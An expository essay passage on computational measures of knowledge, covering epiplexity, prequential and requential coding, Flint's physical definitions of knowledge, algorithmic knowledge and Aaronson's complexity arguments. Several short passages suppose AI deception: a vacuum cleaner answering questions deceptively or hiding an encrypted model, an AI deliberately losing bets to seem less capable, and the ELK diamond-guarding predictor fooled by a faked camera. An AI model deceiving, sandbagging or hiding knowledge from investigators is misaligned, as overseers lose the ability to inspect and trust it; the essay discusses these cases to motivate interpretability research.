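To prove this, Finzi and colleagues turn any model that compresses the generator's output into a test that recognises it. If a model encodes a string in at least 20 bits fewer than n, it gives that string a probability of at least 2^20/2^n. The probabilities add up to 1, so at most one string in 2^20, or about a million, can be shortened this much. If the generator's outputs were shortened by at least 20 bits much more often than that, a fast test could tell them from random strings by checking their code length. The same argument applies to every other number of bits, so the average saving is at most about 1 + n·ε(k) bits, and a longer model can improve on this model's compression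 by almost nothing.

It follows that running a generator increases time-bounded entropy:

H_Poly(G(U_k)) − H_Poly(U_k) > n − k − n·ε(k) − c.

With a 256-bit seed and a million bits of output, the increase is nearly a million bits, whereas a deterministic program can never increase Shannon entropy. A function with a short, fast inverse could not produce this increase, because a reader could recover the input and encode that instead. The increase is in randomness, not structure, so the theorem doesn't explain how a reader could learn anything useful from computed data.

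Another theorem is about order. A *one-way permutation* is a one-way function f that matches every n-bit input with a different n-bit output. If X is a random n-bit string and Y = f(X), then

H_Poly(X|Y) + H_Poly(Y) > H_Poly(Y|X) + H_Poly(X) + ω(log n),

where ω(log n) stands for something that grows faster than any fixed multiple of log n. Predicting the output first and then the input therefore costs more bits than predicting them in the opposite order, so symmetry of information fails for time-bounded entropy.

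X and Y are both uniformly random, so each takes about n bits to encode on its own. Given X, encoding Y takes almost no extra bits, because f is fast to compute. Suppose a fast model, given Y, assigned the correct X an average probability of 1/n³. Sampling from this model would then invert f with that probability, which is too often for a one-way function. A fast model therefore needs more than 3 log n bits on average to encode X given Y when n is large, and the same argument works with any number in place of 3. This is only a lower bound, so the real difference between the two directions may be much larger.

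These theorems assume that pseudorandom generators and one-way permutations exist, which nobody has proved. Computational relative entropy, which Johannes Jakob Meyer and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a similar limit to telling two quantum sources apart. It measures how quickly the chance of a mistake can fall when the reader may use only polynomially many samples and steps.

### Estimating the length of a trained model

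Nobody can search through all programs for the best model, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how many bits it would take to describe them. Counting the bits in a network's weights would greatly overestimate that number for a large network that has learned little.

Their simpler estimate comes from *prequential coding*, in which a network encodes each batch of data before training on it. Someone who starts with an identical network can decode each batch, train on it in the same way, and then decode the next. Suppose four batches take 800, 600, 500 and 500 bits, and the fully trained network would need 500 bits for each. The first two batches took 300 + 100 = 400 extra bits, which is the estimated description length of the trained network. On a graph of loss during training, this length is the area between the curve and its final level.

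This estimate is a heuristic. The 2,400 bits describe the data and the network together, and subtracting 2,000 bits for the data relies on symmetry of information, which can fail under a time limit. Both numbers are also upper bounds, so their difference could be too high or too low. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, add that the 400 bits don't correspond to any actual code that could restore the network.

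*Requential coding* does provide a code. A "student" network uses a shared random seed to generate numbered candidates for its own training data, and a "teacher" network, usually trained on real data, selects which to use. The code records only the numbers of the selected candidates. It needs few bits when the two networks make similar predictions and more when they differ, so its length reflects how much the student learned from the teacher. Anyone with the seed and the numbers can repeat the student's training without the teacher. Finzi and colleagues report that requential coding typically takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler method. The simpler method's estimate is usually several times larger, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

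In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly justify the simpler estimate. They prove that if a trained network fits its training labels almost perfectly, its average description length is at most the number of extra bits averaged over possible training sets. The result doesn't cover the epiplexity estimates for text and images, because networks leave most of the information in those data unpredicted.

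### Three cellular automata

An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell gets a new value that depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to take a starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. The dataset for each rule had 100 million tokens.

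| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's value | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | High | Low |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if at least one neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, the row moves one place to the right at each step and every value flips. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the networks only had to learn a shift of 48 places, and they did so quickly. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly with more training. This rule produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, so a network can gradually learn more about them without predicting everything.

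The programs that generated the three datasets differ only in an eight-bit table and take almost the same time to run, so neither their Kolmogorov complexity nor their running time would explain the difference in what the networks learned.

The analyst's choice of reader matters as much here as it does for V-information. An ordinary program can apply any of these rules 48 times to a row of 64 cells in 3,072 updates. For 100 million cells, it would need 4.8 billion updates, far less computing than it took to train the networks. By the formal definition, the best model for all three rules at the experiment's time limits would be a short simulator that predicts every cell, so all three datasets would have low epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues list their fixed type of network as a source of error and expect it to matter little in most cases, but in this experiment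 it determines the result. The measured values describe what transformers can learn when they have to give the final row directly.

Another of their experiments used 64 steps of rule 54 to compare networks that predicted only the final row with networks that wrote out every fourth row along the way. With little computing power, predicting the final row directly worked better, and epiplexity rose as the networks learned more patterns. Above a certain amount of computing power, writing out the intermediate rows worked better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the networks had learned the short rule itself. A reader with more computing power can therefore find less structure in the same data.

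Chess can similarly be played by a short, slow program that searches every line of play, or by a long, fast one. AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules alone. Those rules take only a few hundred bytes, but AlphaZero's networks have tens of millions of parameters.

A model can also need structure that the program behind the data doesn't have. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, using a random table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. They gave the network this table with the entries for none, some or all of the symbols hidden. With nothing hidden, the network only had to look up the probabilities. With everything hidden, it only had to estimate them from the sequence so far, which the program that generated the sequences never has to do. With some entries hidden, it had to do both, and the measured epiplexity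 was higher than in either extreme.

### Chess games in two orders

Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on chess games from Lichess in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the position first. Like the two telephone directories, the formats have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity. But playing out the moves gives the final position, while working out from a position how the game might have reached it is much harder.

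The networks had between 1 million and 160 million parameters, and the teachers trained on 5 billion tokens. With enough computing power, the position-first format had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, meaning that it was harder for the networks to predict but they also learned more from it. With little computing power, the two formats gave the same results, probably because the networks learned only simple statistics common to both.

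To test whether the extra structure was useful, the researchers further trained a network from each format on 50,000 examples of other chess tasks. The two networks did about equally well at finding the best moves in puzzles, but the position-first network was clearly better at classifying which side was ahead and by how much, using nine categories. Part of this advantage may come from the format of the task, which is to judge a given position. The position-first network had already been trained to make predictions from a position, while the other network's training data included positions only at the end of a game.

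Among the kinds of data the researchers compared, English web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small greyscale images, although the images contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. For larger datasets, the researchers derived a formula from published measurements of how a network's loss falls as its training data grow. If computing power is unlimited, the formula gives about 11 gigabytes of structure for a trillion tokens of text and about 0.6 gigabytes for a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images. These figures use the simpler estimate, so they may be several times too high.

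### Limits of epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some n-bit datasets grows at least in proportion to log n. This lower bound is tiny, since log n is about 20 for a million bits, but experiments suggest that some datasets have very high epiplexity.

The proof uses data made of a random string and the output of a secret function applied to it. The function depends on a fixed key, and its output looks random to any fast reader without the key. A model with the key built in gives a lower total than any very short program, so the best model can't be very short. No fast reader could work out the key from examples of the function's output, yet the definition allows a model that contains it and counts only the model's length. Epiplexity therefore doesn't fully answer Finzi and colleagues' own objection to V-information. Their estimates count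 training time, because the model there is a training run that the reader repeats, but the formal definition doesn't count the time needed to find the best model. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity that measures how much structure is available, regardless of how a learner extracts it.

Epiplexity can also change greatly when the programming language changes slightly. Suppose one model takes 600 bits and leaves 7,000 bits unpredicted, and another takes 4,000 bits and leaves 3,601. Their totals are 7,600 and 7,601, so the first model is the best and the epiplexity is 600 bits. A slightly different language could shorten the second model by two bits, which would make it the best and raise the epiplexity to 3,998 bits. Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a fixed constant between languages, but epiplexity has no such guarantee because it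 is the length of only one part of the best description.

A measure can also depend on what the reader already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a risk model that learns about market crises from a simulator. If the model sees only the simulated prices, it may have a lot to learn from them. If it also has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same prices can drop to almost nothing.

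Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure and not its content. In *Compositional Objectives* (2026), Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian prove a similar point about a score that researchers use as a fast substitute for epiplexity when training image networks. They construct two representations of the same data with identical scores. A linear classifier can sort the examples perfectly using one, but does no better than chance with the other.

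*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses "epiplexity" both for the measure with a time limit and for the mutual information between an agent's state and the hidden structure of its environment. A more capable agent can store more of this information, but the mutual information doesn't show whether the agent can use what it has stored. An agent that encrypted everything it had learned with a public key and then lost the private key would keep the same score.

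## Can knowledge be defined as information held in a physical region?

Suppose animals, plants and computers are moving about inside a closed shipping container, and someone claims that knowledge is accumulating in one corner. Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, asked what this claim would mean physically, and how anyone could test it without knowing in advance which parts of the container are agents or computers. The same questions arise if someone claims that knowledge is accumulating in one patch of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules.

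Flint, an independent researcher in AI alignment, asked this question because a physical definition of knowledge might let an investigator find out what a machine knows by looking inside it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might come to understand the psychology of the people it lives with. Its owners would want to find out before it acted on that understanding, but questioning it wouldn't help if it gave deceptive answers.

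Flint required a definition of knowledge to imply that any entity with goal-directed influence over the future must accumulate knowledge, and to do so without taking "agent" or "computer" as basic terms. An older theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske starts from a perceiver instead. His *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* treats perceptual knowledge as an internal state that depends on information and whose content corresponds to the information that produced it.

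Flint tried four definitions of knowledge and found a counterexample to each. None of the definitions accounts for the work of extracting information, so each counterexample is also a test of whether accounting for that work would help.

### Resemblance and the map in computer memory

Under the first definition, knowledge accumulates in a region when the region comes to look more like the system around it. For example, as a ship charts a coast, the lines on its map gradually come to match the shore. One way to measure this is to pair each point on the map with a place on the ground and check how well the brightness of one predicts the brightness of the other.

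The counterexample is the same map in a computer's memory, where the pattern of charges on the chip looks nothing like a coast.

Measuring knowledge by the work needed to extract it handles this case, because the stored data doesn't have to resemble the coastline. Suppose the computer stores an image 1,000 pixels wide, row by row, counting from zero. The pixel in row 300 and column 42 is at address 300 × 1,000 + 42 = 300,042. A reader can find it with one multiplication, one addition and one read, so the file is about as quick to use as the paper. The measure also has to include the decoder's length. Otherwise, a blank sheet would count as a map whenever the decoder itself contained the coastline.

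### Mutual information and the computer's casing

The second definition requires the mutual information between a region and its surroundings to increase. Mutual information depends on probabilities, so an investigator would have to run the container many times from different starting positions. Suppose a computer uses a camera to find an object that is equally likely to be in any of 16 places, then stores the object's position. Its memory has 0 bits of mutual information with that position before the search and 4 bits afterwards. It doesn't matter how the computer encodes the position, so this definition also works for the digital map.

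But the light that reaches the camera also hits the computer's casing, where photons can excite electrons or break chemical bonds. Together, these tiny changes may carry as much information about the object as the memory does. Flint gives a larger example of a rock orbiting the Earth. Photons from the Earth leave an enormous amount of information about human affairs on its surface.

One commenter replied that the casing carries this information only if other influences on it are sufficiently predictable. Otherwise, those influences could hide the object's position, just as flipping bits at random hides a message. However, many weak traces can together reveal the position. Suppose each of a million spots on the casing has a 50.1% chance of being marked if the object is on the left and a 49.9% chance if it is on the right, independently of the others. Checking one spot is barely better than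 guessing, but a reader who checks whether more than half of the spots are marked will be right about 98% of the time.

This takes a million readings, while getting the answer from the computer's memory takes one. The work of extraction therefore distinguishes the memory from the casing only by degree, and someone has to decide how much work is too much and what counts as one reading. Complexity theory starts with symbols that a machine can already read, so it doesn't cover the difficulty of detecting a broken chemical bond.

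Mutual information also fails to measure what a computer learns about itself. Suppose a computer uses an electron microscope to make a circuit diagram of its own processor. The mutual information between the whole computer and itself is its entropy, however well it has mapped its circuits. But the diagram does reduce extraction work, because the computer can then look up whether two transistors are connected instead of using the microscope to find out.

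In the comments on Flint's post, duck_master defended mutual information as basically the right definition of knowledge about the world, as long as one specifies a level of description. duck_master argued that the rock in orbit has knowledge of human affairs when described as a quantum object, and that someone who examined it for long enough could learn about them. It doesn't have this knowledge when described as a macroscopic object, with only its rough composition and largest fractures. TAG asked how knowledge could ever be absent on this view, and duck_master answered that an object always has some knowledge but can lack knowledge of a particular fact.

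This position is consistent, and anyone who uses mutual information has to choose the variables first anyway. A coarse description also leaves out many details that are hard to read, so it partly accounts for the work of extracting information. But it doesn't account for differences in that work when two stores hold the same readable symbols in different arrangements, as the two telephone directories do.

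### The recorder that builds no model

The third definition makes the level of description part of the physics. A *digital abstraction layer* is a way of grouping a system's detailed states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. In a computer, many arrangements of electrons count as a "high" memory cell and many others as "low". Anyone who knows which cells are high and which are low can predict the computer's next step without tracking the electrons. DNA has a similar layer, with one group of molecular arrangements for each of the four bases. Most groupings don't allow this kind of prediction. In the Game of Life, for example, knowing whether each row has an odd or even number of live cells is generally not enough to predict which rows will be odd or even at the next step.

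Knowledge is then the mutual information between the high-level states in a region and the detailed state of the whole system. This definition excludes the marks on the casing, which are not part of such a layer. It also gives the right result for the computer that scans its own processor, because the high-level states of its memory come to carry information about its hardware.

Flint's counterexample is a computer that records everything it observes and does nothing else. By this definition, the computer gains more knowledge than a person who can't recall their observations but can build models from them and act on those models. Flint would worry less about a vacuum cleaner that had stored videos of people than about one that had worked out their psychology.

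Mutual information fails here because of the data-processing inequality. A model that a program computes from the recordings alone adds no information about the world, and deleting the recordings afterwards usually loses some.

Suppose a camera takes one picture of a room every second for 1,000 days. At 100 kilobytes each, the 86.4 million pictures take up 8.64 terabytes. A program goes through them once and counts, for each hour of the day, how many show somebody in the room. Each of the 24 counts is between 0 and 3.6 million and fits into 22 bits, so the whole table holds at most 528 bits of information. But to find out how often the room is occupied between six and seven in the evening, a reader needs to look up only one entry in the table, compared with checking 3.6 million pictures in the recordings. Making the table takes as much work as answering 24 such questions from the pictures.

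Measuring extraction work therefore repairs the definition for a given set of questions, but it doesn't rank the two stores overall. The table is no use for finding out whether the window was open on a particular afternoon. The recordings also require a decoder that can recognise a person in a picture, and its running time doesn't include the time it took to develop.

Another commenter proposed measuring knowledge by the number of yes-or-no questions that a newcomer to a subject could answer from a region with limited effort. The example in the discussion that followed was a chemistry textbook, the journal papers behind it, the raw data behind the papers, and the laboratory equipment that produced the data. With unlimited effort, the laboratory can answer the most questions, but the textbook takes the least effort to use. Counting questions isn't enough to rank these sources by knowledge,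 though, because the laboratory also makes it easy to answer any number of trivial questions, such as how much each object on the bench weighs.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, distinguishes memorising from knowing by the length of a system's description instead of by time. A system memorises if its description grows with the number of outputs it can produce, and knows if its description stays the same length while the number of outputs grows without limit. A multiplication table for numbers up to 1,000 has a million entries, and one for numbers up to 10,000 has 100 million, but the rules of long multiplication stay the same for numbers of any size.

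This separates the recorder from the model, but a fixed length doesn't guarantee that a system is usable. The short program that solves chess on boards of any size would count as knowing the game, even though it takes exponential time.

### The ship that sinks with its map

Under the fourth definition, knowledge accumulates as an entity's actions become more finely tuned to a particular state of its environment. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) gives the example of a computer with enough power to send one message to a satellite. Suppose the satellite could be in any of 16 positions. At first the computer can only aim at random, so it has a 1/16 chance of success wherever the satellite is. After locating the satellite, it aims at that position, and is certain to succeed if the satellite is there and will otherwise fail. Its average chance of success over all 16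 positions is still 1/16, but the result now depends entirely on the satellite's position.

Flint turns this into a test. An agent spends some time in one environment and is then suddenly moved to another, where its performance is compared with how it would have done if it had been there from the start. The more its performance suffers, the more knowledge it had accumulated about the first environment. A self-driving go-kart that plans its turns from camera images would do badly if a right turn suddenly became a left turn. One that drives straight until it bumps into a wall would do no worse than usual, even if it also recorded everything on a hard drive, so the test gives the right result that it had accumulated no knowledge.

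Defining knowledge by the actions that depend on it fails for a sailing ship that draws an accurate map of a coast and then sinks before anyone uses the map. By this definition, the ship accumulated no knowledge. A commenter called Pattern didn't see a serious problem, since the ship was acquiring information, and knowledge can be lost when its owner dies. But Flint wanted a definition that would apply before anyone acted. A vacuum cleaner with a model of human psychology is a concern even before it uses the model.

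Taking into account the work of extracting information repairs this definition if it refers to what a possible reader could do, but not if it depends on actions that actually happen. Anyone who boarded the ship before it sank could use the map to measure the distance between two headlands in a few seconds. Without the map, they would have to survey the coast. The coming storm doesn't change how long the measurement takes, so the map counts as knowledge while it exists, whether or not anyone ever reads it.

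If the map survives in a sealed chest on the seabed, the result depends on whether fetching it counts as part of the work. Chloe Thompson, another commenter on Flint's first post, distinguished physical obstacles, such as a locked safe, from the complexity of working out an answer, and preferred to leave physical obstacles out of the definition.

Charlie Steiner argued in a comment on Flint's later post that people count the map as knowledge because they expect agents around it to be able to read maps. One could try to predict this from the map's atoms alone, but Steiner thought this would sometimes give strange results unless one also modelled who might read it. On this view, whether the map is knowledge depends partly on things outside the ship.

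A possible reader is also outside the region, but it could be any short program on a standard computer instead of a sailor. This comes closer to meeting Flint's condition that the definition must not presuppose an agent. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of computer matters, but it applies only to strings, so the definition would still need a rule for turning ink on paper into a string.

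In another comment on the same post, johnswentworth suggested treating a lack of information as a constraint on choice. A medieval smith who can't tell different kinds of iron apart has to treat them all the same. With three kinds of iron and two treatments, this leaves only two plans. If someone hands the smith a paper with a different symbol for each kind, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible plans. The paper makes the extra plans available even if the smith never uses them, so this approach would also count the ship's map as knowledge. For a smith with limited time, the model would also have to exclude plans that take too long to work out, such as those that require breaking a code.

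### Decoders that do the thinking

If any possible reader is allowed, the knowledge may come from the reader rather than the region. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, objects that standard formal models allow a rock on the Moon to "know" whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature depends on sunlight. Wolpert instead bases knowledge on the ability to answer questions correctly.

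The definition covers a set of possible histories of the universe. In each history u, X(u) is the question a device is set to answer, Y(u) is its yes-or-no answer, and Γ(u) is the true value of some quantity. The device *infers* the quantity if, for each value γ, there is a question x such that in every history with X(u) = x, the answer is yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ. For example, a device with a dial marked "cold", "mild" and "hot" and a lamp that lights up for yes infers the weather if, with the dial on "cold", the lamp lights up on every cold day and on no other day, and likewise for the other two settings.

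The basic definition doesn't limit how complicated X and Y can be. Suppose a camera photographs a person, and a separate program can tell from any photograph how sleepy the person is on a scale from 0 to 255. Let X be the brightness of the photograph's top-left pixel, also from 0 to 255, and let Y be "yes" if the program's result equals that brightness. If every brightness can occur, the camera and its photographs satisfy the definition, although all the modelling of sleepiness is in Y and none is in the camera. Penalizing the length and running time of the program that computes Y would reveal this.

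### A random string and the laws of physics

Chris_Leong, another commenter on Flint's first post, argued that a collection of particles represents knowledge only within some frame of interpretation, and doubted that knowledge has a good definition independent of any goal. Flint asked whether there was no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe in a form that any intelligent species could decode. Chris_Leong suggested an approach based on Kolmogorov complexity. Flint replied that a random string and a string describing the most fundamental laws of physics would both have high Kolmogorov complexity. He wanted to know why the second string gives an agent that receives it power over its environment that the first doesn't.

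Suppose the shortest description of the laws is 10,000 bits long. It has about the same Kolmogorov complexity as 10,000 coin tosses, and neither string can be compressed any further. The difference lies in how the strings relate to other data. Thompson proposed measuring the knowledge that a store r contains about x by

K(x) − K(x|r),

the number of bits by which having r shortens the description of x. If x is a long record of experiments, the coin tosses shorten it by almost nothing, while the laws may shorten it by thousands of bits.

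However, being given the laws r can't shorten the description of the data x by much more than the length of the laws themselves, about 10,000 bits, no matter how many experiments they explain. This is because x can be described by stating the laws and then using them to describe the data, so K(x) is at most about K(r) + K(x|r). For trillions of bits of data, a saving of 10,000 bits is tiny. The measure leaves out the work of discovering the laws, because the shortest program for x may already contain them. For a reader with only the data, universal search could take on the order of 2^10,000 steps, and physicists, who search much less blindly, have needed centuries.

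Thompson soon withdrew the proposal, realising that it confused Kolmogorov complexity with computational complexity. For example, under the formula, an RSA number contains nearly all the information about its prime factors, although no published method can feasibly extract them.

A string can also be incompressible and highly informative but useless in practice, like the first 10,000 bits of Omega. The laws of physics are easier to use, though not for every question. Calculating a planet's path is quick, but known general methods for calculating a large molecule's exact behaviour from quantum theory take exponential time. A chemistry textbook might therefore add little Kolmogorov complexity to the laws and still save a chemist an infeasible amount of computation.

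In reply to duck_master, Flint explained that he was looking for something that was both informative and ready for action. duck_master then suggested that knowledge is actionable if its representation is simple enough for an agent to act on without much difficulty. A computer that stored only cryptographic hashes, which are scrambled fingerprints of data, would have knowledge that it couldn't act on. (This depends on how many possibilities there are. A reader could recover a four-digit code from an ordinary hash by hashing all 10,000 codes.)

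Flint doubted that simplicity was enough to make stored information knowledge. Someone could record the Moon's path by carving marks into a piece of wood every night. The carvings would be very simple, but they wouldn't contain actionable knowledge in the way that a textbook on Newtonian mechanics does, even if the textbook were a PDF with a much more complicated format. The carvings would probably be quicker for finding where the Moon was on the tenth night, but the textbook makes a wider range of questions easier to answer, including those about tides, cannonballs and the orbits of other planets.

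duck_master had also suggested testing what an agent knows by asking it questions or offering it bets. Flint agreed that bets are a good measure when they are available, but an AI might deliberately lose money to appear less intelligent than it is. He therefore wanted to examine its internal state directly.

The work an outside investigator must do to extract information could be a misleading measure of how usable it is to the machine that stores it. A vacuum cleaner might keep a model of its owners in an encrypted file and store the key elsewhere in its memory. An investigator who hadn't found the key would get nothing from the file, but the vacuum cleaner's own program could use it almost at once. A measure of usability should therefore also consider any program the machine itself might run. Abram Demski's *L-knowledge* does this by considering every program whose length and running time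 together stay below a limit.

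## Knowledge as what a short and fast program could read off

The standard formal model of knowledge, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962, has no such limit on length or running time. In this model, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. For example, someone who has seen only that a playing card is red considers 26 cards possible. None is a spade, so the person knows the card isn't a spade.

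The model works less well for mathematics. The product of two large primes has the same factors in every possible world, so in the model anyone who knows the product also knows the factors. In general, the model's agents know every theorem and every consequence of what they know, an assumption called *logical omniscience*. Mutual information is similarly idealised, since it doesn't account for the work of reasoning either.

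Logical omniscience is hard to remove because it comes from a harmless-looking rule: an agent that knows A, and knows that A implies B, also knows B. The agent can't reason without this rule, but applying it enough times leads to every consequence of what the agent knows, however remote. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, illustrate the problem with tic-tac-toe and chess. Many adults know how to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, and nobody knows how to do so at chess, but the standard model treats the two games alike. The games differ in how much reasoning they require, so Artemov and Kuznets argue that a solution has to measure that amount.

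Other logicians use *hyperintensional* models, in which an agent can know one statement without knowing another that is logically equivalent. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the modelling task as balancing idealisation against the agents' logical abilities, and extends it to ignorance. In the standard model, for example, no agent can be ignorant of whether a theorem is true.

### Algorithmic knowledge and the complexity test

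In 1994 Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed *algorithmic knowledge*, which gives the agent a program for working out what it knows. Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that the program takes a statement and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent knows the statement if the answer is "Yes". In the original version, the program also takes the agent's local state, which corresponds to the store.

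An agent's decoder might test whether a stored number is composite by dividing it by every prime up to 31. For 1,591 it finds no divisor and has to return "?", because a larger prime might still divide the number. A decoder that also tries 37 returns "Yes" for the same stored number, since 1,591 = 37 × 43.

A program is *sound* if it returns "Yes" only for statements true in every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only for statements false in at least one of them. A program that always returns "?" is therefore sound but useless. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* points out that the logic treats both "No" and "?" as a lack of knowledge.

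The framework leaves the choice of program open. A program can return "Yes" for exactly the statements on any finite list, so the framework can describe any pattern of knowledge without explaining it. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* narrows the choice by requiring the agent to derive its answers from fixed rules. For instance, an eavesdropper's rules might let it derive a message from the encrypted text and the key together, but not from the encrypted text alone.

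Artemov and Kuznets instead compare the work of proving a statement F with the length of the claim "the agent knows F". A system of logic passes their strong test if a polynomial-time program can turn every valid claim of this form into a proof of F. It passes their weak test if a proof of polynomial length always exists, even if it is hard to find.

The usual logics of knowledge fail the strong test unless P = NP. In these logics the claim "the agent knows F" is only one symbol longer than F, so a program that passed the test would quickly find a proof of any valid F. Running this program on "not G" would show whether some choice of true and false satisfies the formula G, because the program would return a proof exactly when no choice does. That would solve 3-SAT, and with it every NP problem, in polynomial time. Similarly, the usual logics fail the weak test unless every valid propositional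 formula has a short proof, which most theorists doubt.

*Justification logic* passes because its claims include reasons. In this logic, t:F means "t is a justification for F". If s justifies "F implies G" and t justifies F, then s·t justifies G, so a long chain of reasoning produces a long justification. In an earlier paper, *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, Artemov and Kuznets showed that a program can use the justification to reconstruct the proof quickly.

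Stores of information do differ in this way. For centuries, anyone could write down Fermat's Last Theorem in one line, but that line was no help in proving it. The proof of the Four Colour Theorem in the proof checker Coq, by contrast, gives another computer enough information to verify the theorem. But the tests apply to whole systems of logic, so we can't use them to tell whether a particular machine knows a particular fact.

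Ho Ngoc Duc's logics of algorithmic knowledge instead count the reasoning steps sufficient to reach a conclusion. Artemov and Kuznets object that an agent will reach it in that many steps only if it chooses the right ones. For example, someone who could prove a theorem in 50 steps may not know which 50 steps to take.

### The largest known prime and the next one

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asks what it means to know a number. The largest known prime at the time was p = 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has about 13 million decimal digits. Let p′ be the first prime larger than p. This describes exactly one number, and a program can find it by testing the numbers after p one by one. The search must end because there is always a prime between a number and its double. Yet nobody would accept p′ as the new largest known prime.

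Kolmogorov complexity doesn't explain why we can be said to know the prime p = 2^k − 1 but not p′, the first prime above it. The program for p′ is only slightly longer than the program for p, since it adds a fixed search routine. Aaronson's explanation is running time. Given k, a program can write out p in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. Aaronson knew of no similarly efficient program that provably finds p′.

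Part of the difficulty is that no one has proved the search is fast. Cramér's conjecture states that the gap between neighbouring primes of n digits never exceeds about n². If so, the search tests only polynomially many numbers, each in polynomial time. By Aaronson's criterion, a proof of the conjecture would therefore make "the first prime larger than p" a known prime. The Riemann hypothesis implies only a much weaker limit on the gap, about n × 2^(n/2).

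The philosopher Robert Stalnaker pointed out another puzzle. Many people can confirm in their heads that 43 × 37 = 1,591, since it is 40² − 3². Far fewer can name the prime factors of 1,591, although the fact is the same. Aaronson suggests that knowing a fact often means knowing how to answer a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. People have a fast method for the family of multiplication problems but not for the family of factoring problems.

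An agent's knowledge of methods can follow simple rules of reasoning without making the agent omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham gave a short list of axioms for functions that are feasible to compute. Under one of them, if f(x) and g(x) are feasible, so is f(g(x)). The functions that follow from the axioms are exactly those that a program can compute in polynomial time. An agent that can compute all of them still can't play perfect chess on boards of every size, because that takes exponential time.

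However, one question can belong to several families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard when treated as a question about an arbitrary large number, but trivial when treated as one about a number ending in 0. Aaronson concludes that a person knows the answer if they know a fast method for some family and recognise that the question belongs to that family. This criterion gives no rule for choosing the family in advance.

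### A waterfall that plays chess

If the decoder can be any program, almost any object can seem to hold any answer. Hilary Putnam and John Searle gave versions of this argument, which Aaronson calls the waterfall argument. Suppose a waterfall has ten possible starting states, s₁ to s₁₀, which are followed by states t₁ to t₁₀. We can label each sᵢ with the number i, and each tᵢ with the remainder when 7i is divided by 11, so that t₁ is 7, t₂ is 3 and t₃ is 10. With these labels, the waterfall multiplies by 7 modulo 11. Given enough states, other labels would make it play chess. Searle concluded that what a physical system computes depends on an observer, and used this to argue against the view that the mind is a computer.

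Aaronson replies by asking how anyone would use the waterfall to choose a chess move. A program would have to turn the chess position into a state of the water, wait, and turn the resulting state into a move. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that needs similar time and memory and doesn't use one. If so, the decoder does all the computation, just as the labels contain the whole multiplication table in the example with ten states.

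Complexity theorists face a similar difficulty when they compare problems that are all solvable in polynomial time. They call one problem at least as hard as another if a program that can look up answers to the first can solve the second. But a polynomial-time program could ignore those answers and solve the second problem itself, which would make all these problems equally hard. They therefore restrict the program, often to about log n bits of working memory for an n-bit input, or about 20 bits for a million-bit input. Aaronson applies the same reasoning to waterfalls. He argues that calling two computations equivalent means something only if the translator between them is too weak to do either one itself.

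The decoder needs a limit on its running time as well as its length. With unlimited time, a short decoder can extract everything computable from a store, including the factors of an RSA number and the halting answers in Omega.

Limiting only the decoder's running time also fails, because a long decoder can itself contain the answers. Aaronson considers a table with a suitable reply to every possible conversation of up to 10^20 bits. The table would be far too large to fit in the observable universe, but a program could find the right entry in about as many steps as the conversation has bits. A decoder containing this table could produce suitable replies even when reading a rock, but the replies would come from the decoder.

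### Three levels of knowledge

Demski was responding to a problem in AI safety. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. A *predictor* inside the system forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the series whose forecast they like best. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast would then look fine, even though the predictor's internal state contained the information that the diamond would be gone. That internal state is the store, and the aim is to train a decoder, called the *reporter*, that uses it to answer questions.

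Demski asked how much computation the reporter might need, and distinguished three kinds of knowledge. *Probabilistic knowledge* is anything that a reporter with unlimited computation could infer from the predictor's state. For example, if the predictor represents how a long line of dominoes stands, the reporter has to work out how they will fall. This definition therefore includes conclusions that the predictor never reached.

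*Computationally accessible knowledge* is what a slightly different version of the system could report. Demski's example is a book about SuperSort, an imaginary sorting algorithm faster than any real one. Someone who owns the book knows how to write SuperSort in a practical sense, because they can look it up, but someone with an encrypted copy and no key doesn't.

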